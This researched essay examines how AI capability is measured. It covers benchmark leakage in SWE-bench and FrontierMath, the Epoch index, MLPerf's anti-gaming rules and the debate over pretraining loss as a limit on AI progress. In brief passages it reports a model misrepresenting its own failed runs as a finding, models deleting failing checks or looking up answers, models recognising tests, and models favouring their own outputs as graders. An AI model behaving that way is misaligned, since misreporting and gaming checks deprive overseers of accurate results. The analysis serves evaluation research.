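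In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the bug description, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In 26 others, the tests checked for extra features. For example, the tests for one mathematics program covered three bugs when the description covered only one. The remaining seven had other faults.

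The 82 flawed problems are 16.4 percent of the benchmark. If models could solve them only by luck or memory, the highest possible score without either would be 83.6 percent, just above the record at the time. The actual maximum is uncertain because OpenAI described the flawed problems as extremely difficult or impossible, and it didn't audit the other 362.

OpenAI then noticed that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems it considered almost impossible. Those 31 are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the record. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the idea that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, and a prediction that hidden tests would check the new behavior. The model had apparently learned about the parameter from the project's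 public release notes.

OpenAI looked for leaks more widely by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 received each problem with its official fix and had 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. A separate model rated the answers, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the solution away. All three tested models recalled exact details of some problems. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini reproduced a fix when given only the problem's identification number.

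This is strong evidence that all three models were trained on some of the solutions. OpenAI also found signs that this exposure made success more likely, but it reported neither the size of the effect nor how many problems each model had memorized. The models may have learned the fixes from the public software projects without training on the benchmark. Even Gemini's answer is compatible with this, because the identification number contains the project's name and the number of the original fix.

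In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI had helped create the test, but it was also a competitor, and a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.5, held the record. The published examples implicate OpenAI's own model as much as its rivals', which makes the findings easier to trust.

OpenAI recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. By June, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 80.3 percent on the new test, compared with 58.6 percent for GPT-5.5, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. The new test still separated the leading models, but its top score was already about as high as the old test's had been.

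### FrontierMath

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a mathematics benchmark that would be hard to leak. More than 60 mathematicians wrote original problems with answers that a program could check, and Epoch published only a few samples. The best models solved fewer than 2 percent of the problems.

In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its new o3 model had scored about 25 percent on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. At about the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which some of the mathematicians who contributed problems said they hadn't known. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch should have been more open. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, although Epoch kept some back to check results independently. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the material.

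No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke this promise. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10 percent, which revived suspicions. But the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and the two tests used different sets of problems and probably different amounts of computing power. The dispute damaged the benchmark's credibility more than it damaged any particular score. Outsiders could not inspect the problems, so they had to trust Epoch, which had concealed its connection with one of the competitors.

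Models had reached 94 percent on the test by September 2026, as Benjamin Todd noted the following month in a review of AI forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on Tier 4, the hardest group of problems. The same announcement credits Astra with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Nobody could have leaked those solutions, because they did not yet exist, so such results are better evidence of ability than any score on problems with known answers. Epoch now also maintains a benchmark of unsolved problems, but nobody knows beforehand how hard each one is or whether it has a solution.

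### What secrecy and renewal cost

Keeping questions private makes them harder to leak but also harder to check. SWE-bench Verified still had dozens of serious flaws after three engineers had reviewed every problem, and outsiders are even less likely to find mistakes in a test they can't read. Epoch began auditing other groups' benchmarks in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that in one batch of reviews, Epoch approved one benchmark, judged three flawed, and had not received enough information to judge four others.

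Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage from leaks, but good questions are expensive. METR, a research group in California, measures the length of the software tasks that models can complete, based on how long human programmers take. It pays those programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could spare that much time. Timothy Lee describes how imprecise the estimates become without enough hard tasks. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, and adding or removing one task might have moved the central figure from about 14 hours to 8 or 20.

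New questions also mean that a score of 60 percent on this year's test can't be compared with 60 percent on last year's unless someone works out how much harder the new test is.

When an outsider runs the test, developers can't choose the most flattering result or setup. But the outsider needs money and access to the models, and developers are the obvious source of both. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Google DeepMind funded and took part in the research behind Epoch's capability index, which compares Google's models with those of its competitors.

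### One index from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, developed the method with about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope *a*, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. In its simplest form, the expected score is:

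score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This resembles Arena's rating formula, with a benchmark in place of the opposing model. Suppose the slope is 0.1 (the numbers here are invented).

| | Easier benchmark, D = 140 | Harder benchmark, D = 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with C = 150 | 73% | 27% |
| Model with C = 160 | 88% | 50% |

Epoch uses a program to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the published scores. If one model has taken only the easier test and scored 73 percent, and another has taken only the harder one and scored 50, the program can still place the second model 10 points ahead, because it can use the results of models that took both tests to estimate how much the tests differ in difficulty. New benchmarks can therefore replace old ones without breaking the series. The method also costs little because it uses existing results.

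Pooling benchmarks into one index limits what a developer can gain from one leaked test, because the model's results on the others still count. Pooling doesn't help if a developer trains for benchmark-style tasks in general, or if many of the tests have leaked. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the index inherits most of the weaknesses of the benchmarks in it.

The scores also change as results come in. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. By late October Epoch listed them at 169 and 166, presumably because it had added new results and re-estimated everything. In *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's Elliot Stewart (2026) puts the recent rise in the index's top score at 14 points a year, so Astra's 3-point increase equals about two and a half months of progress.

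An overall score also hides differences between skills. When Astra first led the overall index, it scored a record 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software engineering, 3 points behind Fable 5.1. A company choosing a model to write software would have done better to ignore the overall ranking.

### The same index score, different work

Epoch has also tested how well models do its own staff's jobs. In the first round, published in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt per task. People graded the results against the standards Epoch applies to its employees.

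Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't make the work 65 percent automated, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of the outputs if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

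*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers newer models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied for the lead on the capability index, but on Epoch's tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. None of the six models tested fully met the employee standard on any task.

Leaked answers are only one possible reason for the gap. Most benchmarks consist of well-defined tasks that a program can grade, while Epoch's tasks require judgment about what matters and how to present it, so two models can be equally good at benchmark tasks and quite different at Epoch's. The gap is also uncertain, because a handful of tasks from one employer can favor one model by chance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks from fields such as chip design,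 law and finance, although it did badly at software engineering. Epoch's results are therefore better evidence that an index can miss large differences between models than that Fable 5.2 is the better worker in general.

Grading by hand takes so much labor that few groups could do it for every new model. AI graders would take less, but Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

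### Why the loudness formula can be public

The ITU can publish the full formula for its loudness meter because knowing it gives an engineer little advantage. The meter measures the whole recording, so the engineer can't optimize only the part being measured and neglect the rest. An engineer can still use tricks such as a brighter mix, but they have to change the sound.

A benchmark uses a few hundred questions to estimate a much wider ability. Someone who has the questions can improve a model's answers to them without improving the wider ability. The benchmark's makers can safely publish the scoring rules but not the questions, and without the questions nobody else can repeat the measurement. A record label that doubts a loudness reading can measure the recording again, but a developer that doubts a rival's score on a private test has to trust whoever holds the questions.

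Under normalization, labels have no reason to inflate a loudness reading, whereas AI developers want the highest score they can get, and every new benchmark gives them another score to raise.

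## MLPerf: test rules agreed among competing hardware makers

Companies that sell AI hardware have agreed on a test, MLPerf, that measures how fast a computer system trains or runs an AI model. Anyone can read the tasks in advance, but this helps less than knowing the questions before an exam, because the system still has to do all the work while it is timed.

### Speed claims before 2018

Before MLPerf, each chip maker chose its own model, precision and settings when it advertised a speed. Many used ResNet-50, a program that recognizes what is in a picture. But ResNet-50 had at least five variants (Mattson, Cheng et al., 2019, *MLPerf Training Benchmark*), so two companies quoting a ResNet-50 speed might have timed different calculations.

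A company could also gain speed by sacrificing accuracy. Chips calculate faster at lower precision, which means rounding numbers more coarsely, but the rounding can make the trained model less accurate. The loss may appear only after dozens of passes through the training data, so a short speed test can miss it.

Batch size also mattered. A system processes training examples in batches and adjusts the model after each batch. Larger batches keep more chips busy and raise the number of images processed per second, but the model may then need more passes through the data. ResNet-50 took about 64 passes with batches of roughly 4,000 images and could take more than 80 with batches of 16,000. A company that advertised images per second would have reported only the increase in speed, although the larger batches required about 30 percent more computation.

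DAWNBench, an earlier competition from Stanford University, timed how long systems took to reach a set accuracy. Because entrants could change the model and the training method, it was hard to tell whether a winner had better hardware or a better method.

In 2018 engineers from Google, Intel, Nvidia and other companies worked with university researchers to create MLPerf, which the MLCommons consortium now runs. The companies competed for the same customers, but a company with a fast chip benefits when customers have a reason to believe its performance figures.

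### A pass mark for accuracy

MLPerf Training measures the time a system needs to train a model to a set quality target. Timing starts when the system first accesses the data and stops when the model reaches the target on examples held back for checking. In the first round, the target for ResNet-50 was to identify 74.9 percent of the images correctly.

Suppose a company can run its chip at four levels of precision, and the target is 75 percent (the numbers are invented).

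| Precision | Time per pass | Passes needed to reach 75% | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 seconds | 60 | 60 minutes |
| Medium | 48 seconds | 65 | 52 minutes |
| Low | 40 seconds | 96 | 64 minutes |
| Very low | 30 seconds | Never; accuracy stalls at 73% | No valid result |

An advertisement that counted passes per hour would make very low precision look twice as fast as high precision. Under MLPerf's rule, very low precision gets no credit, and low precision is slower than high precision. The company does best with medium precision, which saves more time by shortening each pass than it loses by needing extra passes. The company can still benefit from rounding, but only if the finished model is good enough.

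A system must reach the target but gets no credit for exceeding it, so Mattson and colleagues set the targets near the best results known for each model. Lower targets would have made the test cheaper to run, but accuracy fluctuates more early in training, so luck would have affected the times more.

To reduce the effect of luck further, entrants in the early rounds ran each image task five times and each of the other tasks ten times. MLPerf dropped the fastest and slowest runs and averaged the rest. According to MLCommons' results page, *MLPerf Training*, the results are still uncertain by roughly 2.5 percent either way for image tasks and 5 percent for others. A lead of 1 or 2 percent is therefore weak evidence that one system is faster.

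A companion test, MLPerf Inference, measures how fast systems run models that are already trained. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) sets most of the test's accuracy minimums at 99 percent of the original model's score. The original ResNet-50 scored 76.46 percent, so an entrant's version had to reach at least 75.70. This rule lets every entrant trade the same amount of accuracy, about three quarters of a point, for speed.

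Unlike loudness normalization, which removes the reward for loudness, MLPerf still rewards speed, because customers want it. It removes only the reward for sacrificing accuracy to gain speed.

### Fixed models and free ones

Entrants choose between two divisions. In the closed division, they all use the same model and data and may change only certain settings, though they can rewrite the software for their own chips as long as the calculation stays mathematically equivalent, apart from permitted differences such as precision. In the open division, they can change the model and the training method but must perform the same task on the same data. Only the closed division allows a direct comparison of systems, because a fast result in the open division may come from a better model or training method rather than a better chip.

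The closed division of the inference test also bars entrants from retraining the model, removing parts of it or storing answers to repeated questions. They may not exploit anything peculiar to the test, such as the fixed random number that determines the order of the questions.

MLPerf also labels each system by availability. A system counts as "available" only if its hardware is on sale or for rent and its software is a supported version for general use. This rule discourages companies from building software only for the test.

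### Rivals check the code

Entrants hand in their code and logs along with their results. Under a 2024 version of MLPerf's submission rules, they then have about a week to inspect one another's entries and file objections. A committee of entrants and working-group chairs tries to settle each objection by "grudging consensus". If it can't, the entrants vote, with one vote per organization. The rules let a company vote on objections to its own entry because its competitors vote too. A two-thirds majority can exclude an entry, for example because it is deceptive.

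During the review of a training round, a company may also copy a rival's settings for a task and resubmit, as long as it changes nothing else. Several entries in the first two rounds improved this way. Copying reduces the advantage of companies that can afford a long search for the best settings, so the results depend more on the systems themselves.

Automated checks help enforce the rules. One tests whether a system is storing answers by comparing its speed on repeated questions with its speed on distinct ones. Others replace the random seed or the whole data set.

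The first inference round, in October 2019, showed that entries needed checking. Reviewers found about 40 problems in roughly 180 closed-division results, and MLPerf released only 166 of those results. Some entries missed the accuracy target or answered too slowly, and some entrants had misread the rules. Reddi and colleagues don't say whether anyone cheated. Scripts caught many of the problems, so only about three engineers had to go through the entries by hand.

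One weakness of the review is that a company can withdraw its results after seeing that it has lost. Entrants receive a summary of the results soon after the submission deadline and can withdraw their own until shortly before publication. The review's discussions and votes are confidential, and outsiders never learn how many results are withdrawn this way. After publication, MLCommons can still correct or invalidate a result, and it records such changes in a public log.

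MLCommons enforces the rules through its trademark. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require a company that runs the test without a review to call its result unverified. But the trademark protects only the name, so a company can still advertise any speed from its own test.

### Who takes part in 2026

Eight years on, large chip makers still compete under these rules. MLCommons (2026) reported record participation in the training round published in June, which added two tasks. The entrants included the cloud company Nebius and the server maker Supermicro. In MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026), a collection of statements by the entrants, AMD described its entry as its most comprehensive so far.

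The latest training round followed on November 16. Google (2026) published ten results, some on its own Ironwood chips and some on Nvidia's. Nvidia's systems used up to 10,240 chips, according to *MLPerf Training v6.1* (Schilling, 2026). The tasks now include reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. Nvidia's platform was the only one with results on every task, according to the company's own article, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026).

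### Missing results, tuning and cost

Companies choose which MLPerf tasks to enter, so a company can avoid any it expects to lose. Nvidia submitted a complete set of results, but other companies were more selective. In the inference round of April 2026, Google did not enter its current chip, and AMD submitted nothing for DeepSeek-R1, the most advanced model in the test, though it said it planned to later. The newsletter Key Context reported both absences in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) reports that the results of Nvidia, AMD and Intel were only partly comparable because the companies chose different system sizes, models and conditions.

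A missing result doesn't prove that a chip is slow. Mattson and colleagues note that some chips serve only certain uses and that some models can't be trained on the largest systems. For this reason MLPerf publishes no overall score. Still, a buyer can't tell from a missing result whether the chip was unsuited to the task or would have lost.

Another criticism is that companies tune their systems to the benchmark's tasks. Between the first two training rounds, six months apart, the best results for 16-chip systems improved by an average factor of 1.3, although the hardware was the same and some accuracy targets had risen. Mattson and colleagues believe that much of the gain came from general software improvements that also reached customers, but they did not measure how much faster models outside the benchmark ran. Rule changes also explain part of the gain.

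MLPerf replaces its tasks as the field changes, which limits how long such tuning is useful. For example, it replaced GPT-3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a newer language model from Meta. But a small set of tasks can't represent every use. *AIBench Training* (2020), which introduced a rival set of tests, warned that relying on a few tests like MLPerf's could mislead people. Its designers had an interest in saying so, but Mattson and colleagues found that the dataset for their own first recommendation task was small enough to fit entirely in a system's memory, unlike the data real services use.

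Taking part is also expensive. An entrant needs engineers to adapt the code, enough chips for repeated runs, and staff to attend meetings starting at least eight weeks before the deadline. It must be a member or test partner of MLCommons. In 2019 more than 100 organizations were building chips for running AI models, but only 14 entered the first inference round. Some of the others probably had no finished product, so cost explains only part of the difference. MLPerf limits which settings entrants can tune, partly to help companies with fewer computers.

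The entrants also control much of the test. They choose the tasks through working groups, though an outside advisory board usually has to approve new ones. They also settle disputes among themselves. One co-chair of the inference group in 2026 was an engineer at Dell, which sells AI servers. Each organization has one vote, so Nvidia can't outvote its rivals directly. But companies that sell or rent systems with Nvidia's chips also vote, and they may share some of its interests. Because the votes are secret, outsiders can't check whether this affects decisions.

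### Official advice on testing language models

Developers of language models have no equivalent of the closed division. They choose which benchmarks to report, how to word the prompts and how much computation to allow for each answer. Official bodies have begun to write common guidance, but it is mostly advice.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidelines, on January 30, 2026. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run them, and analyze and report the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST took comments until March 31 and appears not to have published a final version by early December.

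The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, built on the draft in July. Its ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside testers to grade every model's answers by the same criteria. It lets them use different prompts and settings for different models when they want to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. This is reasonable, but it restores some of the freedom that MLPerf's closed division removed. The comparison is unfair if a tester spends a week adjusting one model and an hour adjusting another.

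The network suggests adjusting prompts on 70 to 80 percent of the questions and reporting the score only on the rest. This prevents testers from fitting their prompts to the scored questions, but it makes the score less precise. On a 500-question benchmark, only 100 to 150 questions would be scored. If a model answers half of 100 questions correctly, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, compared with about 4 for all 500. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that large benchmarks need a smaller share for tuning. A companion report from NIST, AI 800-3, offers statistical methods for estimating this uncertainty and applies them to results from 22 models.

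The network also advises testers to keep full records and look for cheating, such as a model that searches for the answers online or deletes the checks it is failing. But it doesn't choose a benchmark, fix the settings or give rivals a right to inspect one another's tests, so two testers could follow all the advice and still publish scores that aren't comparable.

NIST has started to run tests itself. A program announced in July 2026 uses questions that developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The program is small so far, and Executive Gov reports that its first phase centers on three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

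None of NIST's guidance binds developers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to doing so. It requires evaluations that others can reproduce and whose results hold outside the test. Developers don't have to sign the code, but signing gives them a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The code sets a standard for evidence but doesn't prescribe a common test.

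Government purchasing could also press AI developers to use common tests. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to support the evaluation of AI systems during procurement. A customer that large could refuse models without a score from an agreed test, much as European broadcasters can refuse a commercial that misses the loudness target. The government does not seem to have set such a requirement, and Congress, which made the television industry's loudness guide compulsory, has not done the same for NIST's guidance.

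## Perplexity as a common measure of AI capability

On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a common measure of AI capability in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Each published figures that AI companies normally keep secret. Both want developers to pace AI, which means limiting how fast the most capable systems advance, usually until safeguards catch up. They disagree about how much such a limit can depend on one number, the pretraining loss.

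### How to calculate the loss

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. The pretraining loss is its average error when it predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next token. The tester does this for every token in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

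L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Perplexity is e^L, where L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ is the model's loss, N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i* after reading everything before it. Researchers therefore also call L the log-perplexity. In the debate over pacing, people often say "perplexity" when they mean the loss.

Suppose two models read "I" and then assign these invented probabilities to the rest of Raschka's sentence.

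| Next token | Model A | −ln p | Model B | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 5% | 3.00 | 5% | 3.00 |
| like | 40% | 0.92 | 50% | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 2% | 3.91 | 4% | 3.22 |
| **Loss** (average) | | 2.61 | | 2.30 |
| **Perplexity** | | 13.6 | | 10.0 |

Model B predicts better. Its perplexity of 10 means it does as well, on average, as if it were choosing each token from ten equally likely candidates. OpenAI's published losses are all below 1, partly because the company tests its models on program code, which is more predictable than conversation. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.1.

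A good predictor is also a good compressor. If a model gives a token probability p, a program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so tokens with a high probability take up little space. At a loss of 0.76 nats per token, the test text takes about 1.1 bits per token. Pachocki therefore treats training a better compressor and training a better predictor as the same thing.

### Why better prediction should mean more ability

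Pachocki argues that modern AI's techniques for different skills mostly harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. To predict all kinds of text well, a model needs much of the knowledge and skill that went into writing it. For example, a model can put a high probability on the right digits after "37 × 43 =" only if it can multiply or has seen that calculation before.

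Most tokens don't test this skill, so a large gain in ability may barely change the average loss. Suppose ten tokens in a text of 1,000 are hard, and a new model gives each of those ten a 50 percent chance where the old model gave it 1 percent. The loss falls by only 0.039, which is still more than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its much larger successor GPT-4.5. But a model that made every correct token 4 percent more likely, say by learning the company's formatting habits, would lower the loss by the same amount, so the loss alone can't distinguish the two improvements.

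Experience suggests that the loss usually reflects real ability. In smaller models, it predicts success on multiple-choice tasks better than model size or training compute does. Raschka is fascinated by how well OpenAI's figures still match the performance people notice in practice.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the exchange, gives further reasons for using the loss. It summarizes a broad range of abilities in one number, and it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, although it can't reach zero because no text is fully predictable. It may also be a warning sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that may bring new risks.

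Kaplan accepts much of this, calling the loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan also considers it a much better guide to ability than total training computation, which California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than that, including some that were the most capable of their time.

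### OpenAI's curve and the 0.68–0.70 range

On OpenAI's current test text, GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from the same month reached 0.732.

The loss fell unevenly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research group METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures for OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's products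 improved greatly in those years, so most of the gain must have come from training after pretraining and from the switch to models that reason before they answer.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. As a recent precedent, a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI's unreleased models kept improving by 0.156 a year, they would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the rate before 2026, reaching 0.70 would take almost a year and a half. Less than a year of data is a weak basis for either date. Such extrapolations can fail badly, as did the parabola that predicted a full recovery of recorded dynamics by 2026.

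Predicting what abilities a model will have at a given loss is even harder. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki's range is therefore more a reason for caution than a specific forecast.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the curve's shape is partly due to how OpenAI measured it. The test text is all code, and recent models have trained more heavily on code, so they may have improved less on other text. OpenAI also admits that there is little test text. Anthropic's figures make it less likely that measurement alone explains the curve. On Anthropic's own test text, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, about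 two and a half times as fast. That acceleration is much milder than OpenAI's, but it happened in the same year.

Pachocki also expects that today's methods of checking a model's behavior will work less well in the 0.68–0.70 range, and that models will recognize tests more often. Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity "and other measurements". Developers would commit to staying behind each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone, and could then move on to the next limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the current monitors, which read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering.

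### Different tokens, different test texts

OpenAI measured a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic measured 0.237 for Fable 5.2, but each company used its own data and units, so the figures do not show that Fable predicts text three times as well. Outsiders can compare the shapes of the two loss curves but not their heights.

One cause of the difference is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Shorter tokens contain less to predict, so a model whose tokenizer cuts text into smaller pieces has a lower loss per token even if it predicts the text no better. In this invented example, two companies test their models on the same 1,200 characters.

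| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Characters per token | 4 | 3 |
| Tokens in the text | 300 | 400 |
| Total loss | 228 | 260 |
| Loss per character | 0.190 | 0.217 |

Y has the lower loss per token, but X is the better predictor. A limit of 0.70 per token would stop Y and let X continue.

This is close to the real situation. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) noted that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to any fixed limit per token. Boaz Barak and others at OpenAI quickly answered that they had made no specific proposal and that the correction was easy. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters, as in the last row of the table, is enough. Davidmanheim's complaint was partly that a rival shouldn't have to explain why a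 rule needs correcting to be fair.

The same problem can arise within one company. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published curve may not account for the change. If the new tokenizer packs more text into each token, an uncorrected curve would understate the progress between the two models.

Finding a common test text is harder than correcting for tokens. The text has to be new to every model, because training on it lowers a model's loss misleadingly, much as a leaked answer raises a benchmark score. OpenAI uses its own codebase, which its rivals can't see. If it shared the code so they could run the same test, it would give away trade secrets, and testers could no longer be sure that models hadn't trained on the text.

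Testers could instead use text written after all the models had finished training. This would cost far less than writing new benchmark questions, since people publish new text every day and it needs no answer key. A new text might be easier or harder than the last one, but testers could run older models on it too and adjust for the difference. They would also have to convert the limits, because Pachocki's 0.68 to 0.70 applies only to OpenAI's code and tokens.

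### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's main objection is that the number leaves out some gains in capability. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss, because the developer measures the loss before that stage begins. Chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower the loss either, as Pachocki acknowledges.

Kaplan compares the loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below come from 机器之心's reporting. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the same figures for the older models, slightly rounded.

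| Company and model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI: o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI: o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic: Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
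| Anthropic: Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Anthropic: Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic: unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with nearly the same loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, not the most. A model with a low loss is probably capable, but one with a higher loss may be just as capable or more so.

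The gain in ability for a given fall in loss also varies among recent models. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.2 to the unreleased November model, the loss fell by 0.012, six times as much, but the score rose by only 6.9 points. 机器之心 adds that METR found no acceleration in OpenAI's capability scores to match the sudden fall in its loss.

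These comparisons are strong evidence against a limit that uses the loss alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which allows other measurements. The largest gap also comes from an unusual period, when developers had just learned to train models to reason. How much a limit on the loss could achieve depends heavily on how often that kind of gain happens again.

### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

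In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate this from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). For each one, Ivanov took the base model, the version that exists after pretraining, and measured its loss on text from after the models' training data ended, correcting for their different tokenizers. Ivanov then used a simple formula to predict each model's Epoch capability score from its base model's loss and its release date.

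The formula accounts for 90 percent of the variation in scores. It predicts that, of two models with the same loss released a year apart, the later one will score 6.9 points higher. That is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved as a group, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the estimate holds for the leading companies, freezing the loss would at most halve the speed of progress, although the interval allows for a somewhat larger slowdown or a much smaller one.

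Ivanov's results are also relevant to Ord's worry about code. They hardly changed when the test text was ordinary web pages or a mixture of other material, so measuring on code alone may not distort the comparison much.

Ivanov calls it "far from given" that the estimate applies to a real limit. During those 18 months developers were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit they would move money and staff to later training and to giving models more computation for each answer, so progress at a fixed loss could be faster than in the sample. But some open-weight developers train their models on the answers of stronger closed models, so part of the 6.9 points may come from better pretraining at other companies. A limit on everyone would shrink that part.

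The sample also contains only reasoning models, so it misses the jump from introducing reasoning. From GPT-4o to o3, which OpenAI released less than a year later, the score rose more than three times as fast as in Ivanov's estimate, at a nearly constant loss. A limit on the loss would have little effect during another advance of that size.

Ivanov thinks halving the speed would be better than nothing and might even be the right amount, so it wouldn't make the proposal a bad one.

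### Making a model look weaker

Developers want their models to look more capable than they are on a leaderboard, but a capability limit gives them a reason to make the models look less capable so that they can continue development. Under a limit, they are like a mastering engineer who wants a record to sound loud but measure low because the player will normalize its loudness.

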